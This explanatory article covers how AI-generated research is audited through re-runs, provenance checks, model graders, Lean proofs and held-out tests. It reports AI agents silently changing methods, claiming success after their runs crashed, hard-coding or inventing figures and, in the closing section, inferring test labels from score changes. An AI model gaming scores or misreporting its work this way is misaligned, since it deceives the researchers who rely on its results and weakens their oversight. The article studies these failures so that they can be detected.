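# Mechanical checks and model-based grading for auditing AI-generated research

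## Research pipelines, audits and error rates

An automated research pipeline is a chain of AI programs that takes a research topic and returns a finished paper. Most pipelines use large language models to write both the text and the code, and most work in fields like machine learning, where every experiment can run on a computer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines a research agent as an AI system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. A language model does not qualify if a person decides every step. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a fully automated system can produce a paper for as little as $15. Having an expert check that paper usually costs more, so much of the checking is now done by code and other language models.

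### From an idea to a paper

Suppose a researcher gives a pipeline a one-line instruction to find a cheap way to make text classifiers more accurate. A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories. In this example, it sorts product reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones.

The research agent's idea is to train the classifier on short reviews before long ones. It writes down the problem, the gap in earlier work, the motivation and the method, which are the four parts of a research idea in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026). It searches a database of papers, finds no similar work and keeps the idea. For the experiment design, it picks 20,000 reviews from one online shop for training and another 2,000 for testing. It plans two classifiers that differ only in the order of their training reviews (sorted by length, or shuffled),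 with five runs of each from different random starting points. It then writes and runs the code, which produces a log and a results file with ten accuracy scores. In the analysis, the agent averages the scores for each order and gets 91.4% for sorted and 88.9% for shuffled. For the write-up, it produces a paper whose abstract states that training on short texts first makes text classifiers more accurate. A second language model reviews the paper, gives it 6 out of 10 and recommends acceptance.

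Real pipelines follow much the same course, though their designers divide it into different stages. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe The AI Scientist, which works in four phases: it collects ideas and discards those too close to published work, runs experiments and takes notes on them, fills in a blank conference template section by section, and passes the result to an automated reviewer. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) has 23 stages, each with a contract that specifies the required inputs, the expected outputs and the conditions for acceptance, such as at least two falsifiable hypotheses. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, have six agents work in one shared folder, where the idea note, the hypotheses, the code, its output and the paper outline accumulate as files. Each agent builds on the files it finds,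 so a mistake in an early file can end up in the paper.

### Five claims and an audit

The paper on review sorting identifies five claims: the idea is new, the code does what the paper describes, the reported number is real, the result generalises, and the conclusion follows. Each can be false even if the other four are true.

A novelty check can fail if the agent searches for the wrong words. For example, a search for "sorting by length" may miss the literature on curriculum learning, the long-established practice of training models on easy examples before hard ones.

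The code can differ from the description without producing an error message. Some training libraries shuffle the data by default. If the agent doesn't turn this off, the sorted list goes back into random order, both classifiers are trained the same way, and the 2.5-point gap between them is due to chance. An agent may also change the method on its own. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift, and describe a coding agent that hit time limits early in a long training run and replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one.

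A number is real if the experiment in the paper produced it. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce published machine-learning claims, instructs an auditor to check whether the agent invented the figure, wrote it into the code as a constant, read it from a stale file that the run never regenerated, or took it from a materially different experiment. A figure from the wrong experiment is hard to spot because, as *Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out, it can still be arithmetically possible and appear in the output files. For example, the 91.4% might be the best of the five runs rather than their average. *RECLAIM* also requires the same checks on the baseline, here the 88.9%, because a baseline that nobody ran, or that ran in a weakened form, gives the new method an unfair advantage.

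The experiment covered one shop's reviews, but the abstract generalises to all text classifiers, which would include those used on legal letters and news reports. The conclusion also follows only if the order of the reviews caused the gain. If the sorted classifier had gone through its data ten times and the shuffled one five times, the extra training could account for all 2.5 points.

An audit is an attempt to find out which of these claims hold. The ISO 9000 standard for quality management, as quoted on the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* page, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process that obtains objective evidence and compares it with stated criteria. The 6 out of 10 does not meet this definition, because it contains no verdict on any single claim and comes from the pipeline that produced the paper. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) base their argument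 in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* on this lack of independence. They call it workflow closure when a pipeline generates, tests, writes and evaluates without outside input. Scientific closure, in their terms, also requires several objectives that are not reduced to one score, validators that are independent of the producer, and a research community that can contest and reuse the result.

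Audits in practice are often narrower. The audit in *ScientistOne* (2026) checks whether the code, the evaluator's outputs and the bibliography support the claims in a finished paper, and it covers only types of claim that are practical to verify.

### Mechanical checks, model graders and the truth

In a mechanical check, code computes the verdict. For the invented paper, a ten-line script could average the five scores in the results file and compare the mean with the printed 91.4%. The script would return the same verdict on every run, but it could not detect the unequal training time. A model grader, also known as LLM-as-judge, is a language model that reads research and returns a score or a list of faults. Given the paper's code, it may well detect the unequal training time. It may also flag a sound choice as a fault, or miss a fault on a second reading that it found on the first.

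Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes similar trade-offs. Code-based checks are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject valid answers that arrive in an unexpected form. Model graders can handle open-ended work, but they cost more, their results vary somewhat, and they need calibration against human experts. Ding and colleagues observe that strong mechanical checks are common at some stages of research and scarce at others.

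A mechanical check can use a language model without depending on the model's opinion. In one of the checks in *ScientistOne*, language models extract the reported score from the paper, which is then compared with the score from a fresh run of the submitted solution. The models can extract the wrong score, but the comparison is still with a computed number. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, labels a finding "verified" if code produced it and can reproduce it, and "raised" if it rests on a model's reading. In Dong's system, a failed mechanical check blocks the work whatever the model's opinion, while an objection from the model alone either blocks the work or goes to a person, depending on the project's settings.

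Dong notes that a mechanical check catches only what its author wrote it to catch, so a pass establishes that one condition held, not that the result is true. The choice of condition therefore matters. In an example from Anthropic, an agent says it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A script that searches the agent's last message for the word "booked" would pass an agent that had booked nothing.

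Measuring how often a check errs requires comparing its verdicts with a ground truth, an answer fixed independently of the check. One way to create a ground truth is to plant faults in sound papers and keep a list of them. Dong warns that the supposedly sound material can also contain real defects that nobody planted, and a correct flag on one of these is counted as a false alarm.

### Recall, false positives and the base rate

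Four quantities describe how a check performs. Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of faulty items that the check flags. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty. The base rate is the share of faulty items in the collection. Recall means little without the false-positive rate, because a check that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

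Take 1,000 research outputs of which 100 are faulty, a base rate of 10%, and two imaginary checks.

| | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 20% |
| Faulty outputs flagged | 60 | 75 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 0 | 180 |
| Precision | 100% | 29% |
| Faulty outputs missed | 40 | 25 |
| Sound outputs passed | 900 | 720 |
| Faulty share of what passes | 4.3% | 3.4% |

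Check B finds more faults, but 180 of its 255 flags are false alarms. Sound outputs outnumber faulty ones nine to one, so even a modest error rate on the sound ones produces more false alarms than correct flags.

Check A is the better choice when flagged outputs are rejected without human review. Check B would reject 180 sound outputs to lower the faulty share of what passes from 4.3% to 3.4%. Check B makes sense as a first screen when an expert or a more expensive check will look at every flag and a missed fault would do real damage, for example because other work will build on the result. With check B, the expert reads 255 outputs instead of 60, and 25 faults get through instead of 40.

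How much damage is enough? Habibzadeh (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, treats the same problem for medical tests with a number C, the harm of one missed case relative to one false alarm. Applied to the table, check A's errors cost 40C and check B's cost 25C + 180. Check B comes out ahead only if C is above 12, that is, if one missed fault is worse than twelve false alarms. (Habibzadeh divides false positives by everyone tested, not only by the healthy, so a "false-positive rate" from one paper may not be comparable with that from another.)

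The answer depends heavily on the base rate. With base rate b, recall R and false-positive rate F,

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

If half of the 1,000 outputs were faulty, check B would flag 375 faulty and 100 sound ones, a precision of 79%, and the break-even value of C would fall to 1.3. If only 10 were faulty, it would flag seven or eight of them along with 198 sound outputs, giving a precision under 4% and a break-even value of 132. A benchmark with equal numbers of faulty and sound items therefore overstates how well check B would perform on a stream of mostly sound papers.

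Recall and the false-positive rate carry over better from one setting to another. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats their medical equivalents as stable for practical purposes, but notes that study design and the population tested can shift them. That caveat probably matters a lot for research audits. A check with 75% recall on planted arithmetic errors may find a far smaller share of flaws in experimental design. The rates also don't show which faults a check finds. Checks A and B must have at least 35 finds in common, but together they could catch anywhere from 75 to all 100 faults.

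### Consistency, validity and importance

Someone who says an AI-generated result "checks out" may mean that the report is consistent with the run, that the run validly tests the claim, or that the claim matters. People easily take evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

A paper is consistent if it matches what happened on the computer. One way to test this is to run the code again. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A re-run of the review-sorting experiment might return exactly 91.4% and 88.9% even if one classifier had trained for twice as long as the other, because the re-run would repeat the unequal training. Similarly, the National Academies note that a second researcher who runs the same faulty code gets a consistent but incorrect result. *The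 Real Reason Reproducible Research is Important* (2014), a post on the statistics blog Simply Statistics, says that many people conflate consistency with correctness. The same limit applies to comparisons between a report and its files. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit that covers function names, parameter values, cited files and reported metrics, and says that it does not replace a separate audit of the claims.

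Validity concerns whether the run supports the claim. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) divides it into parts that also apply to the invented paper. Construct validity is whether the experiment measured what the claim is about. Accuracy on 2,000 reviews is a fair measure of sorting reviews but a limited measure of "text classification". Internal validity is whether the order of the reviews, rather than the training time, caused the difference. External validity is how far the finding applies beyond this shop. Comparing files cannot settle these questions, so an auditor has to examine the design and often needs a new experiment with equal training time or another shop's reviews. The National Academies use "replicability" only for agreement between studies that each collected their own data.

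Whether a claim matters is a separate judgement. The gain of 2.5 points could pass every test and still be useless if a slightly larger model gives the same gain with less effort. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) assesses this separately. Its *Acceptance Criteria* put accurate and convincing evidence for the claims first, and treat the interest of the findings to some of the readership as more subjective. Reviewers who are unsure whether anyone would be interested should assume that someone would, and they may not reject a paper because its method isn't novel enough. If a class report repeats a published paper's experiments and offers no insight beyond the original, the journal can reject it even if every number is right.

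## Re-running code, tracing numbers and checking proofs

The most direct mechanical check on a reported number is re-execution, in which an auditor runs the submitted code again and compares the output with the number in the paper. The auditor can be a person, a script or another AI agent.

### Re-running an experiment

To re-run the review-sorting experiment, the auditor collects the code, the data (the same training and test reviews), the software environment (the versions of Python and every library) and the random seeds (the starting values from which the program derives its random choices). The auditor then runs the code and compares the accuracy in the output with 91.4%.

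*CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether AI agents can reproduce a paper's results by re-running its code. It has 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At its hardest level, the agent gets only the README file, the code and the data, and has to build the environment itself. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) audited the 45 tasks at this level and a companion set from other fields, and found that small differences in how the code was run could change the answer. One task asks for a point on a curve that comes out differently under Python 3.12 than under the original Python 3.6. In another, the script sets its random seed only once, at the start, so an agent that runs only the relevant part draws different samples. A third task gave the same answer in three runs while the benchmark was being built, but two more runs showed that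 the answer varies.

Auditors of AI-generated papers often lack some of what they need to re-run the code. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that more than half of computational results in some fields fail to reproduce even when the original code and data are available. According to the same paper, CORE-Bench's tasks favour projects that already reproduce, because they come from Code Ocean, a platform for packaged research code. A high score on CORE-Bench may therefore not predict success on messier projects.

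When the code works, re-running it is now cheap. The leaderboard page *Claude Code* lists a cost of $87 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to attempt every task at the benchmark's hardest level, or about $2 per task. Nadgir and colleagues had five researchers reproduce single results from 20 papers, with and without an agent. Sessions without the agent lasted about 2.1 times as long as those with it, and in 19 of the 25 assisted sessions the agent did all the work after the initial setup. Both the benchmark and the experiment excluded code expected to run for more than 45 minutes, so neither covers training large models.

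### How close is close enough

A second run rarely returns exactly the same digits, so the comparison needs a tolerance. A common rule comes from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, its function `allclose` accepts a value a as equal to a reference value b if

|a − b| ≤ 0.00000001 + 0.00001 × |b|,

or 1e-8 + 1e-5|b| in programmers' notation. The second term scales with the reference. For an accuracy of 91.4 it allows a difference of about 0.0009. The first term is fixed, and it is there because a purely proportional tolerance would shrink to nothing when the reference is zero.

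The fixed term causes trouble for small quantities. Below a reference value of 0.001 it is the larger of the two terms, and far below that it is nearly the whole tolerance. Suppose a length is 2e-9 metres and the paper reports 8e-9. The reported value is four times too large, but it passes because the difference is 6e-9 and the tolerance is slightly more than 1e-8. A reported value of zero would pass too. Setting the fixed term to suit the quantity would solve this, as would converting the values to nanometres first, so that the check compares 8 with 2 and rejects the reported value.

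For a retrained classifier the same rule is far too strict. A change of graphics card can move the accuracy from 91.4 to 91.3, and the rule would reject that. CORE-Bench instead estimates how much a result varies between runs. Its makers ran each task three times and accepted any answer inside the 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall 95% of the time:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

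where n is the number of runs, s is their standard deviation and t is a constant from a statistical table. For three runs t is 4.30, and the interval extends almost five standard deviations to either side. If three re-runs of the sorted classifier gave 91.1, 91.4 and 91.7, the interval would run from 89.9 to 92.9. That would confirm the 91.4 and exclude the 88.9 of the baseline.

The interval can be too wide or too narrow. If the three runs gave 89.4, 91.4 and 93.4, the interval would start at 81.5 and include the baseline, so the check could no longer distinguish the new method from the old one. If all three runs agree to the last digit, s is zero and the interval has no width, so a correct answer that differs in the twelfth decimal place fails.

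### Correct answers that a strict grader rejects

The zero-width interval did cause false alarms. In December 2025, the CORE-Bench team's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Opus 4.5 scored 78% at the hardest level under automatic grading and 95% after the team checked its answers by hand. The automatic grader had rejected eight answers that the team judged correct, nearly a fifth of the agent's correct answers. Some differed from the stored answer only by rounding, and others came from questions with more than one valid reading. The team also removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online.

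Nobody noticed these errors when the benchmark was new, because the best agents then scored around 20% and most got stuck long before they had an answer to grade. As agents improve, real failures become rarer and grading errors make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

The later audit by Nadgir and colleagues also found errors that favoured the agent. In 20 of the 45 tasks, an agent could get the answer from a file already in the folder, without running the paper's code. In one task, the agent had to give the label of the blue line in a plot, which it could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours. The team removed or repaired the affected tasks and loosened the grader, which now adds the NumPy tolerance at the edges of the prediction interval and accepts an unrounded value where the stored answer is rounded. Agents still do very well on the corrected version,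 and the best one solved all 39 tasks.

### Tracing a number through the files

A provenance check takes less compute than a re-run because it doesn't execute the paper's code. A script takes a number from the paper, looks up the file and entry it is said to come from, repeats any averaging or rounding, and compares the result with the paper's number. The ten-line script described earlier for the review-sorting paper is a simple example. A stricter version also compares the results file with the log and checks the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, to confirm that it hasn't changed since the run.

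Rounding can also cause a script to report a mismatch when every score in the paper is real. Suppose the unrounded averages are 91.44 and 88.86. A writer who rounds them to 91.4 and 88.9 before subtracting gets a gain of 2.5 points, while a script that subtracts first and rounds afterwards gets 2.6.

A pass means only that the files agree. If an agent makes up the number 91.4, types it into the results file and copies it into the paper, the check passes. Comparing both files with the log doesn't help if the log contains the same invented number, and this consistent fabrication is a known weakness of provenance checks. Re-running the code exposes a number that was typed in by hand, because the code produces a different one. But if the agent wrote 91.4 into the code as a constant, the re-run prints 91.4 too, and a person or a model has to read the code to find the fabrication.

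A paper can also fail re-execution but pass a provenance check, or the reverse. An honest paper may fail the re-run only because its random seed was lost. If the author mistyped a number, the paper fails the provenance check even though its code runs perfectly.

### Why a paper is harder to check than a bug fix

Often an agent's task is to reproduce a published result from the paper's description, and an auditor then has to check the new code without the original. The obvious model is software repair, where agents fix a reported bug and the fix is checked with tests of what the program should do in particular cases. At least one test fails before the repair, and it usually still fails if the repair is wrong.

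A paper typically gives one number to reproduce, and that number depends on choices the paper may not state. Suppose an agent tries to reproduce the 91.4% from the text alone, but the paper doesn't specify which 2,000 reviews formed the test set, which seeds were used, or whether "accuracy" averages over all reviews or over the two categories. A correct implementation might reach 90.1% on a different test set, while a faulty one that never sorts the reviews might reach 91.2% because its test reviews happened to be easier. The faulty version is closer to the target, and the agent has no test that would reject it.

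Widening the tolerance so that a correct version passes also lets more faulty ones pass. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce a well-known method for finding the passages that answer a question. The expected score was 0.78, and the accepted range was 0.73 to 0.80. That range is sensible because the agents had only a laptop graphics card and limited time, but a bug that lowered the score by 0.04 would still pass.

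Results from CORE-Bench suggest that both problems occur in practice. Nadgir and colleagues sorted 56 failed attempts by cause, and in the largest group, with 18 attempts, agents had computed or reported the wrong quantity. In one task, several agents calculated the right kind of score for the wrong layer of the data. Agents that made a targeted fix to the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that gave up on it and wrote their own version. The gap was just as large on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, so a tendency to rewrite code on difficult tasks probably doesn't explain it. The bad rewrites could be counted because CORE-Bench's makers had already run the original code, but an auditor with only the paper has no correct results to compare against.

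### Code that runs without testing the claim

An agent that runs low on memory or time may shrink the dataset, end training early or, as in Trehan and Chopra's example of implementation drift, switch to a simpler method. The program then finishes without an error, so it passes a check that only tests whether the code ran. Yu and colleagues call such silent changes methodological hallucinations and built a system, ABE-Ralph, to prevent and detect them.

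ABE-Ralph starts from a contract, a structured file that lists the paper's claims, datasets, baselines, required code components, expected scores and computing budget. The agent works through eight main steps, which include reading the contract, finding the genuine dataset, doing a trial run on five to ten samples, doing the full run and writing a report. The contract also limits how the agent may respond to a crash. If the graphics card runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink the images from 256 to 64 pixels a side, because that would change the experiment.

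Three levels of checks follow. The first is a mechanical check of the numbers. The new method must beat or trail its baseline as it did in the original paper, and its score must lie within a set relative error of the original score. The second uses a language model as a grader, which reads the report and judges whether the results support the claims. The third is another mechanical check, which parses the code and looks for the required components.

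The system tried to reproduce 30 published machine-learning methods. The code ran robustly in 93% of cases, but only 13 of the 30 runs passed all three levels. The other 17 had 33 faults between them:

| Fault | Runs affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished experiment | 16 | An image generator completed 4 of 12 planned conditions |
| Silent change of protocol | 6 | A text summariser started from random weights, not from its pretrained version |
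| Core method or comparison missing | 5 | The agent queued the baselines but never ran them |
| Conclusion reversed at small scale | 4 | An image model that relies on large-scale pretraining lost to older designs without it |
| Results stored under an unexpected name | 2 | The file said "acc" where the checker looked for "accuracy" |

The summariser scored 55% below a rival that it had beaten in the original paper. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the original claim was false, but the agent had tested something else. In another run, all nine attempts at the continuous-control tasks crashed, and the agent reported success based on a much simpler task. The faults in the last row are false alarms like those CORE-Bench's grader produced, because a result can be correct even if its label is wrong.

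These counts show that "the code ran" is weak evidence, but they don't show how well ABE-Ralph detects faults. A run counts as clean if it passed ABE-Ralph's own checks, and the paper doesn't compare those checks with an independent ground truth, so some of the 13 clean runs may contain faults that all three levels missed. The accounts of individual runs also call for caution, because the paper says in one place that an agent replaced a question-answering model with a text lookup, and in another that the model answered from memory when its search failed.

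The procedure in the appendix is also less mechanical than the design. The numerical level checks that the results file has entries for the right datasets and method, but does not compare their values. The code level searches the main program for the required components, so a component that is present but never used could pass. The language model decides the verdict unless a component or the whole results file is missing. That model receives the claims and the report, so its verdict depends on the agent's own description of what it did.

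Yu and colleagues tried to measure what each level contributes by disabling them one at a time. An average quality score of 44.2 fell by 0.7 points without the numerical level, by 1.6 without the code level and by 5.5 without the model's reading. However, they disabled each level by deleting the related instructions from the agent's prompts. The drops therefore measure how much worse the agent worked without those instructions, not how many faults each level catches.

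### What a proof checker guarantees

Proof assistants such as Lean provide a much stronger mechanical check for mathematical claims. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. It breaks every proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of the logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check doesn't depend on random seeds or numerical tolerances, and anyone can repeat it.

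The kernel also applies the same rules whether a proof came from a mathematician or from a language model that guessed most of it after a thousand failed attempts, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the author. Few papers have offered this assurance, because translating a proof into formal steps used to take a lot of work. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, used case studies to argue that the work had often become manageable.

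Lean's check guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Authors can add their own axioms. Mintpath, in *p-neq-np-lean*, advertises a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP, although P versus NP is still an open problem in computer science. The package contains no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, but it adds two axioms, described as classical results with published proofs. If either is false as written, for example because its author dropped a condition from the published theorem, the conclusion may be false too. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so an auditor can find additions like these in seconds, but checking whether they are true takes longer.

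It is harder to check whether the formal statement means what the paper claims in words. Lean's definitions can differ from ordinary usage. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may change its meaning without warning. An author can also define a term too loosely. If "prime" accidentally included every odd number, the kernel would accept an easy proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but this would bring Goldbach's conjecture no closer to a proof. The kernel can't catch such errors because it checks the proof against the definitions in the file, not against what the author meant.

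### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A result from October 2026 shows how much can depend on the exact statement. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that, for some constant δ above zero, no algorithm solves every such formula in 2^(δn) steps, which would make exponential growth unavoidable. Hundreds of papers relied on it to argue that other problems are hard.

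On 26 October OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, found by one of its models and checked in Lean (covered in Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). Anthropic announced its own refutation the same day. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). The exponent divided by n is 1/√log n, which falls towards zero as n grows. For any δ > 0, the algorithm therefore takes fewer than 2^(δn) steps once n is large enough, so the hypothesis is false.

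According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the written paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. The machine check therefore covers the refutation but not the paper's stronger bound. To check that bound, a reader has to follow the written argument or wait for a second formal proof.

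Even for the headline claim, someone has to read the formal statement and compare it with the hypothesis. They have to check that the Lean file defines 3-SAT in the usual way, counts the steps of a realistic computer, and measures those steps against the number of variables. If the file let an "algorithm" be any mathematical function with an arbitrarily chosen step count, the theorem would be trivial, but the kernel would still accept it. This check is far shorter than checking the whole proof because it covers only the final statement and the definitions behind it.

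Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model found the proof on 16 October and that Lean checked it the next day. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. All three asked people not to treat their participation as certification. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said that AI may soon do most of the solving, leaving people to verify and explain the results.

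A theorem can also differ from its announcement. OpenAI told journalists on a press call that a model had solved one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published result was narrower than the announcement had suggested, and that OpenAI would not claim the million-dollar Millennium Prize for the problem. The publication included a Lean proof that took 17 hours to write and verify with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anyone can check that proof with Lean's kernel, but to find the difference, someone has to compare the theorem with the announcement.

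## Held-out tests as evidence

Most claims in AI-generated papers are predictions about how well a method will do on new cases, rather than theorems. The usual evidence for them is a held-out test, in which an evaluator scores the finished result using data or tests that the research agent doesn't have while it works.

### What a score on unseen data supports

A classifier that had memorised its 20,000 training reviews would score 100% on them, and 100% again on a re-run. Memorised answers would not help on 2,000 new reviews, so a high score there has to come from patterns that the two sets share. Unlike a re-run, that score is evidence that the classifier will be about as accurate on further reviews from the same source. It is weak evidence of its accuracy on another shop's reviews, and no evidence that the order of the training reviews caused any gain in accuracy.

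A held-out test supports a broader or narrower claim depending on what the evaluator held out. Machine-learning researchers usually hold out individual samples, either from the same source as the training data or from a different one. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that evaluators of general-purpose agents should hold out whole tasks, because these agents have to handle tasks that nobody specified in advance. The paper found that many agent benchmarks had no held-out set, even though most contained only a few hundred samples and were easy to overfit.

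Even a clean test gives only an estimate, because another 2,000 reviews would give a slightly different score. If the true accuracy is p and the test has n independent items, the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the score and p, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a measured accuracy is 1.26 points when the true accuracy is 80% and the test has 1,000 items. For the review classifier, at 91.4% on 2,000 reviews, it is 0.63 points. Halving this error takes four times as many reviews. Averaging five training runs barely reduces it if all five classifiers fail on the same reviews.

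### The best of many candidates

Suppose an agent tries 100 versions of a method, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores each on 1,000 items. The scores scatter around 80% with a standard error of 1.26 points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best version scores about 83.2%, which is 3.2 points above its true accuracy. The gap is 1.9 points with 10 versions and 4.1 points with 1,000.

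Re-execution can't detect this. A re-run of the winner on the same items returns 83.2% again, while 1,000 new items would give about 80%.

The inflation is often smaller in practice. Versions of one method tend to fail on the same items, so their errors aren't independent. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.75, the inflation halves to 1.6 points. Real differences between the versions also reduce it, because part of the winner's lead is then real. But an auditor can't estimate the inflation without knowing how many candidates the agent scored and how it chose among them. Ding and colleagues recorded whether each system disclosed its selection of results, and found that two readers of the same paper agreed less often on this than on whether the code was public.

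A benchmark's scoring rule can introduce the same selection. *MLE-bench* (2024) gives agents 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 16.9% with one attempt per competition and 34.1% with eight. The second figure counts a competition as a success if any of the eight attempts succeeds, so the test results determine which attempt counts. An agent that had to choose one of its eight attempts without seeing those results could match 34.1% only if it chose a successful attempt every time there was one.

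### Using one test set again and again

There is a simple guarantee for candidates that the agent fixes in advance. If it lists k candidates before seeing any score and tests them all on the same n items, then with probability at least 1 − δ every score lies within

√(ln(2k/δ)/(2n))

of that candidate's true accuracy. With 1,000 items and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 points for one candidate, 6.4 for 100 and 8.0 for 10,000. These margins are wider than the average inflation of 3.2 points because they have to cover all the candidates at once, whatever their accuracy. They grow slowly because k appears only inside a logarithm.

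Research agents rarely work from a fixed list. They look at a score, change the method and test again, and each score reveals a little about the particular items in the test set. As an extreme case, take a yes/no test with 1,000 items and 1,000 candidates that guess at random. The best candidate scores about 55%. Now suppose the agent uses the scores to reverse the answers of every candidate below 50%, then lets all 1,000 vote on each item. The vote scores about 79% on this test set and 50% on new items. The error now grows with √(k/n), much faster than the fixed-list margin.

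The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to set aside some data, score the finished work on it once and report the result, whatever it is. If the team then goes back to improve the method, that data has become a validation set (data that guides choices during the work), and the next claim needs a new test set.

Two methods from 2015 let researchers reuse held-out data more often. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues put an algorithm between the researcher and the held-out data. If a candidate scores about the same on the training and held-out data, the algorithm returns only the training score. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with some random noise. The researcher learns little about individual held-out items, and so can test many more candidates before overfitting to them. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt designed a similar rule for competition leaderboards. Competitors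 see a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, so small lucky gains don't accumulate. Otherwise, they see their previous best again.

Ordinary research seems to overfit less than the voting example would suggest. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies what keeps the gap between validation and true performance small when an agent queries one validation set many times. As its title indicates, the paper looks for the explanation in short descriptions. The underlying argument is old. If b bits can describe how to rebuild the final model from the training data, the model is one of at most 2^b that someone could have listed in advance. The fixed-list margin then applies with k = 2^b, however the agent found the model. For a 100-bit description and 10,000 validation items, the margin is 6 points. The vote of random guessers gets no useful guarantee because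 its description has to record which of the 1,000 guessers to reverse.

### Validation and test scores on MLE-bench

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, measured the gap for research agents that compete on MLE-bench. Each agent compares its candidates on validation data and submits one, which the benchmark scores on a hidden test set. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, choosing the submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Real competitors can't see the test scores when they choose, but the difference indicates how much misleading validation scores reduce the share of runs that win medals.

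In those experiments the agents split the data and reported the scores themselves. Hambardzumyan and colleagues instead use a system that fixes the split once, with 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for the final choice. A separate program does the scoring, and the agents receive only the score.

They compared the two arrangements on 30 competitions, measuring the agents' percentile rank on the human leaderboard. With self-reported scores, the agents averaged 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, so two more days of work did not improve their rank. With the fixed split and separate scoring, they averaged 71.8 and 76.0. (These averages come from the paper's main table; its text gives slightly smaller gains over self-reporting, of 13.0 and 18.4 points.) Choosing by test score would have added only about 4 points.

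If the agents had overfitted the data that guided the search, choosing the winner on that data should have worked clearly worse than choosing it on the final 10%, which had played no part in the search. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept rising. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, such as lucky splits and bugs, one of which gave perfect validation scores on any data. Noise also increases the selection effect, because noisier scores make the choice of winner depend more on luck. The new arrangement changed several things at once, so the comparison can't establish which change helped most. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that true overfitting may appear once agents have more compute.

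### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents optimise a computed score for days. The agents' task was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

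The agents never had the test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues say effectively turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and built the next generation on it. Others worked out individual test labels from changes in the score. The team found that limiting submissions suppressed this only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

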